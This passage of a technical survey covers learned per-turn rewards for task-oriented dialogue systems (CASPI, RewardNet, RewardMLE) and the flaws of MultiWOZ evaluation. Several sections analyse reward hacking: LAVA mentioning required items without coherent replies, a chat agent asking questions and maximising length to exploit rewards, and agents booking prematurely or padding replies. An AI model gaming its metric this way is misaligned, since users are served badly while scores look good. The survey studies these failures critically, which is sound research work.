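- BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how many short word sequences a reply shares with the recorded clerk's reply. It serves as a rough measure of fluency.

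The combined score is (Inform + Success)/2 + BLEU.

In this test, the system answers each user message in a recorded conversation, and the next user message is always the recorded one, whatever the system says. If the clerk in the recording asked which day the user wanted to travel, but the system asks how many tickets the user wants, the user still answers "Friday". Cheng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?*, call this a policy mismatch.

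The scores also depend on which script computes them. Nekvinda and Dušek (2021), in *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success*, rescored 13 systems with a single script, and the Inform rate of one, DAMD, fell from the reported 76.3% to 57.9%. The human clerks' replies scored 93.7% on Inform and 90.9% on Success, or 97.9% and 96.6% under the more lenient rules that some scripts use. A system can therefore outscore the clerks without being better at their job.

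### Other ways to reward a turn

The usual hand-written reward for such systems depends mostly on how the dialogue ends. *Guided Dialog Policy Learning* (Takanobu, Zhu and Huang, 2019) used a version for comparison in which a system loses 1 point per turn, gains 80 if it completes the task and loses 40 if it fails. The penalty per turn discourages time-wasting, but it can also discourage useful questions, such as asking the user before booking a three-star hotel when no five-star hotel is available.

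Takanobu and colleagues instead learned a reward from human conversations with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. Their reward estimator $f$ learns to maximise

$$\mathbb E_{\text{clerks}}[f(s,a)]-\mathbb E_{\text{policy}}[f(s,a)],$$

so it gives high values to what clerks do and low values to what the current policy does. The policy then trains on $f(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)$ at each turn, where the second term encourages variety. As the policy becomes more like the clerks, the estimator has to find subtler differences.

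With a rule-based simulated user, this policy completed 86.5% of tasks, compared with 59.1% for the same learning algorithm with the hand-written reward. When Takanobu and colleagues instead gave the sum of the learned rewards at the end of the dialogue, success fell to 76.4%. Delaying the rewards barely changes which dialogues receive the most reward, so this is fairly direct evidence that a reward at every turn makes learning easier. The learned reward's advantage over the hand-written one almost disappeared with a second simulated user, a neural network that often gave unreasonable answers. Success was 19.7% with the learned reward and 18.3% with the hand-written one.

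The estimator measures how closely a turn resembles a clerk's behaviour and receives no label for whether the conversation went well. *Why Guided Dialog Policy Learning performs well?* (2023) examines how much the adversarial training contributes and proposes a way to estimate rewards without it.

Huang, Qi and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-Supervised Dialogue Policy Learning via Stochastic Reward Estimation*, also avoided adversarial training. They fitted a model of how human dialogues progress and used

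$$r_t=\log p(a_t\mid\text{the dialogue so far})$$

as the reward, so a turn earns more if a clerk would probably have done the same at that point. The model can learn from conversations in which nobody has labelled the clerk's actions. With action labels for 10% of the dialogues, the resulting policy succeeded in 81.8% of simulated conversations. A version of Takanobu and colleagues' method that guessed the missing labels reached 58.4%. A drawback of this reward is that it penalises a sensible reply if clerks seldom give it.

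Users' reactions also provide information about single turns. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) trained a system for open-ended chat, which has no task to complete, on 14,232 recorded pairs of a user message and a reply. They rewarded the system for signs of enjoyment in the user's messages, such as positive sentiment, laughter and longer answers, and for asking questions.

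Ordinary Q-learning exploited these rewards. The system asked a question in every turn and always used the maximum length of 30 tokens, which produced phrases such as "where did you say to me?" Jaques and colleagues prevented this by penalising the policy $q$ for moving away from the original language model $p$, so that it maximised

$$\frac{1}{c}\,\mathbb E_q[r(\tau)]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p).$$

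$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ, and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. The total of five human ratings rose from 11.9 to 14.7 out of 35. But users rated conversation quality no higher than with the original language model, so the penalty may mostly have prevented damage.

### How CASPI makes its comparisons

Unlike these methods, CASPI starts from a score for the whole dialogue. It doesn't need a simulated user either. Ramachandran and colleagues proceed as follows:

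1. Divide the training conversations into ten folds. For each fold, train a small dialogue model to imitate the clerks in the remaining conversations.
2. After every epoch, which is one pass through the training data, use the model to predict the clerk's side of the held-out conversations. The user's side stays as recorded.
3. Score each predicted dialogue with a metric $M=\text{Inform}+\text{Success}+\lambda\,\text{BLEU}$, where λ sets the weight of BLEU.
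4. Draw pairs of predicted dialogues and fit a reward network to their scores.
5. Train the final policy on the recorded conversations, giving more weight to turns with higher rewards.

The half-trained models produce both good and bad dialogues, much as T-REX's partly trained agents did with trajectories. After the first epoch, a model may offer a restaurant to someone who wants a train, while later models make fewer and subtler mistakes.

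Half-trained models also help with credit assignment because they may make mistakes that competent clerks seldom make, such as booking a train without giving the reference number. Two predicted versions of the same conversation have the same length and user messages, so any difference in their scores must come from the replies.

For each turn, the reward network takes as input the user's goal, the belief state, and either the system's reply or a label for what the reply does. It outputs a number between 0 and 1. CASPI can use the user's goal, which a deployed system wouldn't have, because it uses the rewards only during training.

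Success is hard to divide among turns because it is all or nothing. Giving a phone number at turn 4 earns no credit if the system fails to give the postcode at turn 7. Ramachandran and colleagues therefore also tried a soft version of the metric, in which two out of three answers earn two thirds of the credit. This score is much closer to a sum over turns, which is what the reward network can represent.

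### Ratios in place of exponentials

A human judge in Christiano and colleagues' system only said which clip was better. CASPI's label also records by how much. For two dialogues with scores $M_1$ and $M_2$, it is

$$\mu=\frac{M_1}{M_1+M_2}.$$

The predicted preference is

$$P=\frac{\phi(R_1)}{\phi(R_1)+\phi(R_2)},$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the sums of the turn rewards. If φ is the exponential function, this is the Bradley–Terry formula from before. Ramachandran and colleagues got better results by leaving the sums unchanged, which gives $P=R_1/(R_1+R_2)$. The loss is still the cross-entropy between μ and $P$.

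Suppose two dialogues score 120 and 80, so the label is 120/200 = 0.6. If their turn rewards add up to 1.8 and 1.2, the predicted preference is also 1.8/3.0 = 0.6. The loss is then 0.673, the lowest possible value for this label, so training does not push the rewards further apart. If the labels were only 0 or 1, training could have kept widening the gap.

The ratio and the exponential form leave different things open:

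| Turn rewards of two three-turn dialogues | Sums | Ratio | Exponential form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 and 1.2 | 0.600 | 0.646 |
| All halved | 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.574 |
| 0.2 added to every turn | 2.4 and 1.8 | 0.571 | 0.646 |

Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number doesn't change the ratio. Adding a constant to every turn's reward doesn't change the exponential form when the dialogues have equal length, but it generally changes the ratio, so the labels determine that constant when the ratio is used.

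However, the constant now depends on where the metric has its zero. Adding 100 points to both scores in the example changes the label from 0.6 to 220/400 = 0.55, although the dialogues are the same. A ten-point lead also gives a higher label between two bad dialogues than between two good ones, since scores of 20 and 10 give 0.667 and scores of 200 and 190 give 0.513.

If the ratio fits every pair perfectly, the rewards in each dialogue must add up to its score times a constant shared by all dialogues. CASPI is therefore close to El Asri and colleagues' regression on dialogue scores, but it uses a neural network instead of hand-designed features and leaves the scale of the rewards free. Comparing dialogues in pairs adds little information, because the labels already determine the scores up to a constant factor.

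Each pair still pushes the rewards of all turns in a dialogue equally, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The derivative of the loss with respect to $R_1$ is $(P-\mu)/R_1$. If two dialogues score 120 and 80, and the rewards in each add up to 1.5, each turn of the better dialogue gets a push of +0.067 and each turn of the worse one gets −0.067.

### Using the rewards to train a policy

The final policy learns from the recorded clerks, with a loss of

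$$L_{\text{det}}=-\mathbb E\big[G_t\log\pi(a_t\mid o_t)\big],\qquad G_t=\sum_{t'\ge t}\gamma^{\,t'-t}\,\hat r_{t'}.$$

Here $o_t$ is the belief state together with the latest messages, and $G_t$ is the discounted reward from turn $t$ onwards. Without $G_t$, this would be behavioural cloning.

Ramachandran and colleagues show the learned rewards for one conversation about a train to Broxbourne. The last column of the table gives $G_t$ for γ = 1.

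| The clerk's turn | Learned reward | Reward from this turn onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Asks which day | 0.0614 | 0.4456 |
| Offers a train and asks whether to book it | 0.1298 | 0.3842 |
| Books it and gives the reference number | 0.2295 | 0.2544 |
| Says goodbye | 0.0249 | 0.0249 |

The booking has the highest reward and the goodbye the lowest, which seems right, though one example is not much evidence. Goodbyes occur in almost every conversation, so they make up a large part of the training when a policy learns to copy all turns equally. CASPI gives the goodbye about a tenth of the booking's weight.

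It is less clear how much weight the booking should get compared with earlier turns. In one formula, Ramachandran and colleagues weight a turn by its own reward, which favours the booking. In the loss above they use $G_t$ instead, which gives the opening question the most weight when γ is near 1. The formulas agree only if γ is 0.

Since no weight is negative, the policy always copies the clerks and only varies how strongly it copies each turn. CASPI resembles PAWS in this way, except that PAWS gives every action in a segment the same weight. Copying also makes errors in the reward less dangerous, because it keeps the policy from searching for whatever the reward overvalues, as the Atari agents did with their frozen rewards.

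The words "safe policy improvement" in the method's name refer to another part of the loss. It maximises

$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{\pi(a\mid b)}{\pi_b(a\mid b)}\,Q^{\pi_b}(b,a)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb E\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_b\,\|\,\pi)\big]\le\eta,$$

where $b$ is the belief state, $\pi_b$ is an estimate of the clerks' policy, and $Q^{\pi_b}$ is the learned reward that the clerks would collect from that point on. The constraint keeps the new policy close to the clerks' policy. Ramachandran and colleagues say that the method guarantees

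$$\Pr\big(V^{\pi}\ge V^{\pi_b}-\zeta\big)\ge 1-\delta,$$

where $V$ is a policy's expected return. With ζ = 5 and δ = 0.05, for example, the new policy would have at least a 95% chance of being no more than 5 points worse than the clerks.

This limits how much worse the policy can get but doesn't guarantee an improvement. The limit is also measured in points of learned reward, so if that reward doesn't reflect what users want, the policy can satisfy the bound and still serve them badly. Ramachandran and colleagues give no values for ζ or δ, and they take the constraint from a method designed for agents that keep collecting new experience. They also have to estimate the clerks' policy from the belief state alone, although the clerks responded to everything the user wrote.

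The constraint didn't apply to their best system. That system builds on MinTL, a dialogue model that writes replies without first choosing a dialogue act, so they trained it with only $L_{\text{det}}$.

### Ten points on the combined score

Ramachandran and colleagues added CASPI to two existing models, DAMD and MinTL. DAMD is small and has no pretraining, while this version of MinTL starts from BART, a large pretrained language model. In this test the systems had to work out the belief state themselves. The figures for CASPI are medians of five runs.

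| System | Inform | Success | BLEU | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAMD | 72.79 | 60.45 | 16.93 | 83.55 |
| DAMD with CASPI | 89.1 | 76.1 | 18.08 | 100.68 |
| MinTL | 84.88 | 74.91 | 17.89 | 97.79 |
| MinTL with CASPI | 94.59 | 85.59 | 17.96 | 108.05 |

Both gains are large, and the small model with CASPI did better than MinTL without it. Nearly all of MinTL's gain came from Inform and Success, which were also used to produce the training labels. With λ = 2, the training metric is twice the combored score, except that it uses a softer version of Success. The results therefore show that CASPI is good at raising this score, but they can't show whether users would be happier.

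CASPI also worked with much less data. The next table gives combined scores, calculated from the three reported measures, for MinTL with and without CASPI.

| Share of the training data | MinTL | CASPI, soft Success | CASPI, all-or-nothing Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 82.2 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| 10% | 87.9 | 91.3 | 100.1 |
| 20% | 88.5 | 99.1 | 102.4 |

With 10% of the data and the all-or-nothing metric, CASPI scored higher than the 97.79 MinTL had reached with all the data, but its BLEU was lower (14.48 against 17.89). Ramachandran and colleagues therefore claimed in 2021 that 10% of the data was enough to beat the best earlier system. In the 2022 version, they raised the figure to 20% because they also compared CASPI with LAVA, a stronger system.

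The soft metric did slightly better on the full data, with 108.05 against 106.81, but clearly worse with 10% and 20% of it. Its Inform rate fell when the data doubled from 5% to 10%. So the experiments don't settle whether a metric that is easier to divide among turns leads to better policies.

Ten people also rated replies to 100 randomly chosen test turns on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which system had written them. MinTL with CASPI had the highest average score for appropriateness and was about as fluent as MinTL alone. This is the best evidence that the gain isn't just an artefact of the metric. But the raters saw each reply after a recorded conversation, and nobody tested the system by trying to make a booking with it.

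### Scoring well with bad replies

LAVA did much worse in these ratings than its automatic scores suggest. Lubis, Geishauser and colleagues (*LAVA*, 2020) first trained it to imitate clerks, then used reinforcement learning with Success as the only reward. In the best variant, reinforcement learning raised Success from 58% to 83%, while BLEU fell from 18 to 12. With a newer scoring script, Success reached 94.8%, compared with 82.3% for the human clerks.

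Ramachandran and colleagues suspect reward hacking. Success depends on whether the required items appear somewhere in the system's replies, and the recorded user's turns stay the same however odd those replies are. A policy can therefore learn to mention the required items without holding a sensible conversation. Nekvinda and Dušek found that LAVA's test replies contained only 708 different three-word sequences, compared with 25,212 in the clerks' replies.

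The suspicion is plausible but unproven. Lubis and colleagues had not tried to raise BLEU, which they considered a poor guide to human judgement. They also warned that keeping the user's messages fixed only approximates a real conversation, and called for tests with users. In *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the same group again criticised the success rate for overlooking mismatches between a reply and its context.

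Ramachandran and colleagues treat a low BLEU score as a good indicator of reward hacking, but this measure can miss cases. HDNO, another system trained with reinforcement learning, was even more repetitive than LAVA, with 315 different three-word sequences. In Nekvinda and Dušek's tests, HDNO still had a BLEU score of 17.8, close to that of far more varied systems.

Some CASPI agents, especially those trained on little data, were "greedy" and booked too early. In one example, a user asks for a taxi and the system books it before the user has given the destination or departure time. The fixed user messages probably contribute to the problem, because the recorded user goes on to supply the missing details and never complains. Giving booking turns extra weight may make the problem worse.

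Other agents were "cautious" and packed their replies with information nobody had asked for. The Success metric encourages this because it penalizes missing information but not extra information. Takanobu and colleagues had reduced this problem in their own evaluation by using an Inform measure that also penalizes unnecessary answers.

### Forty comparisons by a person

Ramachandran and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that a poorly chosen metric could bias the reward and lead to reward hacking, and suggested letting people choose between some of the dialogues. In a small trial, they trained two copies of MinTL with CASPI on 5% of the data, using different random seeds, and had both predict the replies in 40 training dialogues. A person scored the two versions of each dialogue relative to each other. The researchers then trained the reward network on a random mixture of these judgements and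 the metric's labels, and trained a new policy on the resulting rewards.

Three participants rated the new policy higher than the old one for appropriateness and fluency on 24 dialogues. Its appropriateness was now similar to that of DAMD trained on all the data. Ramachandran and colleagues conclude that the reward network can learn criteria the metric doesn't measure.

That would be a remarkable result for 40 comparisons, since Christiano and colleagues needed 700 for a simulated robot. But much of the improvement may have come from chance. The policy was new, the test was small, and there was no control policy retrained in the same way without the person's judgements. All of CASPI's other preferences came from a formula, so the main experiments test whether a network can divide a known score among turns, which is easier than working out what people value from their choices.

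### What is causal about it

Ramachandran and colleagues call their method "pairwise causal reward learning" because it is meant to capture the intention behind a clerk's reply, not just imitate the reply. It comes closest to causal inference in its use of replies from half-trained models, which they call counterfactual because they show what the system might have said in place of the clerk. When a model omits the reference number, the omission does cause its lower score.

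But the models usually change many replies at once, so the network has to infer each one's effect from patterns across dialogues. It could rely on features that only happen to accompany success, as the rewards for Tien and colleagues' robots did. Because the score comes from a program, one could instead replace a single reply, leave the rest of the dialogue alone and compute the score again. That would give the reply's exact effect on the metric in that dialogue, without a reward network.

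Even this would measure only the effect on the score. A misleading reply also changes what the user says next, which the recorded user messages can't show. Cheng and colleagues therefore trained a language model to play the user and respond to whatever the system says. Systems trained with this simulated user reached Inform and Success rates of nearly 98% in conversations with it, though they could have learned its particular patterns as well as the task.

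## RewardNet and RewardMLE: learning from ranked lists of dialogues, from 2023

CASPI compares two scored dialogues at a time. In 2023, Feng and colleagues, some also at Salesforce, tried comparing three or five at once. They built on CASPI's published code and kept much of the method, but replaced its small recurrent reward network with part of BART, the language model behind MinTL. Their reward model also takes the text of each reply as input, whereas CASPI's usually took a label for what the reply does.

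### Matching shares, or matching the order

The new losses, RewardNet and RewardMLE, come from research on learning to rank, which search engines use to order documents. Both losses compare $N$ dialogues of equal length with scores $S_1>S_2>\dots>S_N$, using the sum $J_i$ of the turn rewards in each dialogue $i$. They apply an increasing positive function Φ, either the exponential or a power, to each sum before comparing them.

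RewardNet tries to give each dialogue the same share of the reward as it has of the score:

$$P_S(i)=\frac{S_i}{\sum_k S_k},\qquad P_J(i)=\frac{\Phi(J_i)}{\sum_k\Phi(J_k)},\qquad \ell_{\text{RewardNet}}=-\sum_{i=1}^N P_S(i)\log P_J(i).$$

This cross-entropy is lowest when the two sets of shares agree. For example, if three dialogues score 120, 80 and 50, their shares are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.20. If Φ leaves the sums unchanged, per-turn rewards that add up to 1.8, 1.2 and 0.75 give exactly the same shares.

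With two dialogues and $\Phi(x)=x$, the loss becomes

$$-\frac{S_1}{S_1+S_2}\log\frac{J_1}{J_1+J_2}-\frac{S_2}{S_1+S_2}\log\frac{J_2}{J_1+J_2}.$$

The first fraction is CASPI's label μ and the second is its predicted preference, so this is exactly CASPI's loss.

RewardMLE ignores the size of the scores and uses only their order. It relies on the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices: the judge picks the best dialogue from the whole list, then the best of those that remain, and so on. The loss is the negative log-probability of the correct order:

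$$\ell_{\text{RewardMLE}}=-\log\prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Phi(J_i)}{\sum_{k=i}^{N}\Phi(J_k)}.$$

Suppose the best, middle and worst dialogues have returns of 2, 1 and 0, and Φ is the exponential. The best dialogue is chosen first with probability $e^2/(e^2+e+1)=0.665$. The middle one is then chosen over the worst with probability $e/(e+1)=0.731$. The correct order therefore has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486, and the loss is 0.72. If the returns were equal, all six orders would have probability 1/6, and the loss would be 1.79. With only two dialogues, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

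In this example, the update pushes every turn of the best dialogue up by 0.335, every turn of the middle one up by 0.024, and every turn of the worst down by 0.359. Three separate Bradley–Terry comparisons of the same dialogues would give pushes of 0.388, 0 and −0.388. The difference is small because a ranking of three dialogues contains the same information as its three pairs. Feng and colleagues argue only that each training step uses more information, which may lead to a better reward model when training uses random samples. A list doesn't help divide credit within a dialogue, since every turn in the dialogue still gets the same push.

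### When ranks are safer than scores

Feng and colleagues suggest that RewardMLE may be more robust when the scores are inaccurate. This depends on the kind of inaccuracy, since ranks are safer if the order of the scores is right but the gaps between them mean little. Adding 100 points to every score would change the rewards that RewardNet and CASPI learn, but not those that RewardMLE learns.

Ranks are riskier when some scores are nearly tied. The combined score could easily give three dialogues 118, 117 and 17 if Inform and Success are all or nothing for a single dialogue. Two dialogues that both succeed then differ only in BLEU, which is a poor measure of quality. RewardMLE treats the lead of 118 over 117 the same as that of 117 over 17. If an error of two BLEU points reverses the top two, RewardMLE learns the reversed order, while RewardNet's shares hardly change. Feng and colleagues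 did not add errors to the scores to test which loss is more robust to them.

The lists could also mix easy and hard tasks. The method compares dialogues of the same length because these probably involve tasks of similar complexity, but their goals can differ. The reward model receives the user's goal as input, so it could fit part of a ranking by giving a higher reward to every turn of an easy task. That wouldn't change which reply it scores highest in a given conversation, but it would make the dialogue model copy clerks more strongly when their task was easy.

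### From rewards to replies

Once the reward model is finished, Feng and colleagues freeze it and train a dialogue model based on MinTL. The part of the loss that concerns replies is

$$\ell=-\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\big[\hat r(o_t,a_t,g)\log\pi(a_t\mid h_t)\big]-\alpha\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(o_t,a,g)\big].$$

Here $h_t$ is the conversation so far, $g$ is the user's goal, $a_t$ is the clerk's recorded reply, and the reward model uses only the belief state from the observation $o_t$. The first term trains the model to copy the clerks' replies, with more weight on turns that have a higher reward. If every reward were 1 and α were 0, this would be MinTL's ordinary training objective.

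The second term rewards the model for its own replies, which CASPI's version for MinTL didn't do. The model can therefore learn to give replies that no clerk gave, but it can also learn to give ones that the reward model scores too highly. Training it to copy the clerks at the same time limits this risk.

The usual way to train on the second term is REINFORCE, which samples a reply and raises its probability in proportion to its reward. The gradient estimate is right on average but very noisy, because each word comes from a vocabulary of more than 30,000. The reward measures how good the sampled reply was, but not which other words would have been better.

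The Gumbel-softmax trick gets more information from each sample. Let $l_i$ be the model's raw score for word $i$. If we add a random number $\epsilon_i$ from the Gumbel distribution to each score and pick the word with the highest total, we get each word exactly as often as the model's probabilities require. A hard choice has no useful derivative, however, so the trick replaces it with a mixture:

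$$f_i=\frac{\exp((l_i+\epsilon_i)/\lambda)}{\sum_j\exp((l_j+\epsilon_j)/\lambda)}.$$

Suppose three words have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the random numbers are 0.1, 1.5 and −0.3. Ordinary sampling would pick the second word. With λ = 1, the value that Feng and colleagues use, the reward model instead receives a mixture of 39% of the first word, 58% of the second and 4% of the third. The reward's derivative then shows whether more of each word would raise the reward. The reward model has to read the reply itself because a gradient can't pass from a separate label back to the words. But the reward model learned from real text, so it may misjudge mixtures of words.

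Feng and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a toy problem with 30 options whose rewards rise evenly from 0.501 to 0.533. REINFORCE settled on an inferior option, while Gumbel-softmax found the best one. The problem is especially hard for plain REINFORCE because it reinforces any option it tries by almost the same amount. Subtracting an average reward first, a common remedy, would probably have helped.

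### Each turn on its own

Feng and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so the model is trained to maximize only the learned reward for each reply. Including later rewards would have required a second network to predict them, which they found could make training unstable and increase the computation needed.

This simplification makes the division of reward among turns much more important. Suppose that at some turn the reward model gives 0.5 for asking the user's price range and 0.6 for booking straight away. The dialogue model learns to book. Now suppose we add 0.2 to the reward of every question and subtract 0.2 from the turn after it. If no dialogue ends with a question, every total stays the same, and so do both losses. But asking now gets 0.7, so the dialogue model learns to ask. This change is potential shaping, so an agent that maximized the total reward of the whole conversation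 would behave the same way in both cases.

Scores of whole dialogues can't show which of these two reward functions is right, and Feng and colleagues don't test the rewards of single turns. They don't compare these rewards with human labels for turns or report results with a larger discount factor.

Their benchmark would probably not reveal much harm from short-sighted replies, because the user's messages are fixed regardless of what the system says. With real users, a question that earns little reward itself may affect whether the booking succeeds.

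### Two points above CASPI

The table gives the results on MultiWOZ 2.0, averaged over five runs. Feng and colleagues reran CASPI themselves, using its official code.

| System | Inform | Success | BLEU | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASPI, rerun | 91.37 | 82.80 | 17.70 | 104.78 |
| RewardNet, lists of 3 | 92.77 | 84.28 | 17.74 | 106.27 |
| RewardMLE, lists of 5 | 91.49 | 83.38 | 18.97 | 106.40 |
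| RewardNet with policy gradient | 92.63 | 84.32 | 18.35 | 106.83 |
| RewardMLE with policy gradient | 93.09 | 83.90 | 18.04 | 106.54 |

The new methods gain between 1.5 and 2 points. Ramachandran and colleagues reported 108.05 for CASPI, higher than any average in the table. They reported the median of their runs and Feng and colleagues report the mean, but this explains very little of the difference, because the median of the rerun is 105.03. The unexplained gap of about three points is larger than the new methods' gain.

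Results also vary with the random seed. Over five seeds, CASPI scores between 103.4 and 105.8, RewardNet with the policy gradient between 105.0 and 109.0, and RewardMLE with the policy gradient between 105.7 and 107.6. Both new methods beat CASPI on every seed. Standard 95% confidence intervals based on these runs put RewardNet's gain between −0.2 and 4.3 points and RewardMLE's between 0.4 and 3.1. The improvement is probably real, but five runs are too few to show how large it is or which of the two losses is better.

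On MultiWOZ 2.1, which has corrected labels, the averages were 105.40 for CASPI, 106.62 for RewardNet and 107.11 for RewardMLE, but each new method beat CASPI on only three of the five seeds. Feng and colleagues also added their rewards to GALAXY, a stronger dialogue model. Its average rose from 104.46 to 106.57 with RewardNet and to 107.73 with RewardMLE. Without the learned rewards, GALAXY's scores ranged from 100.1 to 109.5, and its best run beat both reward-trained versions on the same seed. The learned rewards seem to have helped mainly by preventing bad runs.

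It is hard to tell how much of the gain over CASPI comes from using lists, because the reward network changed too. The ablation on list length isolates the effect of lists better, since it keeps the rest of the system the same. Feng and colleagues found that lists could beat pairs, more clearly with RewardMLE than with RewardNet, and they think the best length depends on how reliable the scores are. RewardMLE was also less sensitive to the choice of Φ, with a combined score of at least 104 for every function tested. Adding the policy gradient raised the score by 0.56 points for RewardNet and 0.14 for RewardMLE, both well within the variation between seeds. Changing the policy gradient's weight α also made little difference.

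With less training data, the new methods did much better than MinTL. The next table adds the scores that Ramachandran and colleagues had reported for CASPI with the all-or-nothing version of Success. Feng and colleagues left these out of their comparison.

| Share of the training data | MinTL | CASPI, as reported | RewardNet | RewardMLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 82.2 | 92.9 | 87.1 | 90.5 |
| 10% | 87.9 | 100.1 | 99.1 | 98.4 |
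| 20% | 88.5 | 102.4 | 99.8 | 100.2 |

CASPI's scores are higher in every row. They come from a different team's runs, and the full-data results show how much that can change the scores. Even so, these results don't suggest that lists are especially useful when data are scarce.

Ten people also rated replies to 50 test turns without knowing which system had written them. They found the new model's replies more appropriate and more fluent than those of CASPI and GPT-Critic, another system trained with offline reinforcement learning. As in CASPI's human evaluation, the raters judged single replies. This suits a model that optimises each turn separately, but it doesn't show whether the model's conversations would succeed more often.

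### How far to trust the benchmark

A gain of two points is also small compared with the differences that can come from how researchers compute the scores. Systems on MultiWOZ usually write placeholders instead of names, addresses and phone numbers. Nekvinda and Dušek found that 13 systems inserted these placeholders in five different ways. Changing only the placeholders in the reference replies could move a system's BLEU score by up to 2 points, and sometimes changed which system scored higher.

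The Inform measure has similar problems. Some scripts, including MinTL's, count an offer as correct if any place that matches the system's search also matches the user's goal. When Nekvinda and Dušek rescored a small version of MinTL with stricter rules, Inform fell from 80.0% to 73.7% and Success from 72.7% to 65.4%. They also found that 174 of the 1,000 test dialogues have goals that appear in the training or validation data, so a system can partly rely on memory.

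These problems affect the comparison with CASPI less, because both methods use largely the same code. Comparisons with other systems are less reliable. For example, in the MultiWOZ 2.1 results, Feng and colleagues list a combined score of 105.25 for a system called UBAR, copied from UBAR's original paper. According to Nekvinda and Dušek, UBAR's scores were high because its evaluation used some of the correct answers. In a rerun on MultiWOZ 2.0, UBAR scored only 98.56.

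Later studies have tried other ways to measure success. *MAC* (2025) uses a language model to judge whether the system met all the user's requirements, and reports the best of five runs along with their mean and standard deviation. The model may have its own biases, but it doesn't penalise a reply for being worded differently from the clerk's.

### Labelling the steps after all

Du, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding What Matters*, used MultiWOZ's labels for single turns to write a reward for each step by hand. One part of the reward rises as the model correctly records more of the user's requirements. The other rises as its reply includes more of the information the user requested. If $G$ is the set of correct values for a turn and $\hat G$ the set the model has produced so far, each part has the form

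$$R=\frac{|G\cap\hat G|}{|G|}\exp\!\Big(-\alpha\,\frac{|G\setminus\hat G|}{|G|}\Big).$$

The exponential penalizes values that are still missing, and here α controls the strength of the penalty. With three of four values in place and α = 1, the reward is 0.75 × 0.78 = 0.58. The reward changes as the model writes, so the model gets feedback even within a turn.

Du and colleagues avoid the credit assignment problem by treating every turn as a separate episode with its own correct answers. Their larger model reached a combined score of 111.5 on MultiWOZ 2.0, compared with 101.1 after supervised training alone. The smaller one scored 106.9, about the same as RewardMLE, with higher Success (88.3 against 83.9) and lower BLEU (16.6 against 18.0). The models are built on Flan-T5 instead of BART, so these results aren't a direct comparison of written and learned rewards.

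The hand-written reward is also very close to the metric, so a model trained to include the requested values should do well on a measure that counts them. The formula doesn't penalize extra information, so it could encourage the overlong replies that some CASPI agents produced. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may miss some of what matters in a dialogue, and that it depends on a fixed list of things users can ask for. They suggest building a learned reward model on top of it.

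Zhang (2025), in *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality*, trained a reward model to judge single replies, using constructed examples of good replies and of five types of inappropriate or incoherent ones. After deployment, the system learns from conversations with users by scoring its own replies with this model, so nobody has to label them. As few as 30 real conversations were enough to improve performance significantly on four small booking tasks.

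Such a model learns directly what a bad turn looks like, rather than inferring it from scores for whole dialogues. But it can detect only faults that resemble the constructed ones, the same weakness as in D-REX's noisy rollouts. It may also give a good rating to a reply that fits the conversation but doesn't bring the user closer to a booking.

### Task-oriented dialogue in 2026

Recent work has mostly moved away from learning a turn reward by ranking recorded dialogues, and some of it uses no reward. In *ESAinsTOD*, Teng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained language models using only supervised learning on 11 dialogue datasets with more than 470,000 turns, and they report clearly better results on MultiWOZ than earlier systems. A larger model trained on more varied examples can evidently make up for treating all turns as equally important.

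In *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model practise customer service for the Chinese delivery company Meituan with a simulated user, and scored both the whole conversation and its turns. The simulated user rates its satisfaction at the end, and every turn receives that rating. A second language model adds a score for how well each turn follows principles such as empathy and company rules. The system also subtracts a penalty for costly decisions such as paying compensation. Different turns can therefore get different rewards, but the turn scores don't depend on what the turn contributed to the result, so a kind reply earns credit even if it doesn't help solve the customer's problem.

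Satisfaction may be the wrong thing to divide among turns. In *GAUGE* (2026), a panel of people rated conversations with customer service agents. Of the conversations they found satisfactory, 57.5% had failed at the task, almost the same as the 57.3% failure rate in the whole sample. Even if such ratings were divided perfectly among the turns, an agent trained on them would learn to please people but might not learn to complete tasks such as changing a flight.

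Rewards for single turns can also make an agent worse. Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, trained agents to handle airline bookings by looking up and changing records in a database. They first chose turn rewards that seemed sensible, such as 1 for a correct change and 0.3 for a lookup. With these rewards, their larger model succeeded in 54% of test conversations, down from 58% before training. When it was rewarded only for the final result, it succeeded in 68%. They attribute about 70% of the 14-point gap between the two training methods to a lower learning rate, which leaves roughly four points for the turn rewards.

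To fix this, Modecrua and colleagues compared successful and failed conversations. Lookups were about equally common in both, so they reduced the reward for lookups to zero. They penalized changes that weren't part of the correct solution because these were more common in failures. Much like CASPI and RewardNet, this method infers a turn's value from the results of whole conversations. Like those methods, it can't show that a lookup is essential if every agent does it. With the new rewards, the model succeeded in 69.5% of conversations, only 1.5 points more than with a reward for the final result alone. That difference is about three of the 200 test conversations.

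*Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) makes sure that turn rewards at least agree with the result for the whole dialogue. The method, which trains simulated users, generates several dialogues from the same starting point and averages the turn rewards in each. It then measures every turn against the mean μ and standard deviation σ of those averages:

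$$A_t=\frac{r_t-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose μ is 0.5, σ is 0.1, and a dialogue has turn rewards of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Its turns get −1, 1 and 3, which average to 1, the same value that the dialogue as a whole would get. But −1, 3 and 1 also average to 1, so the match doesn't show that the right turns got the credit.

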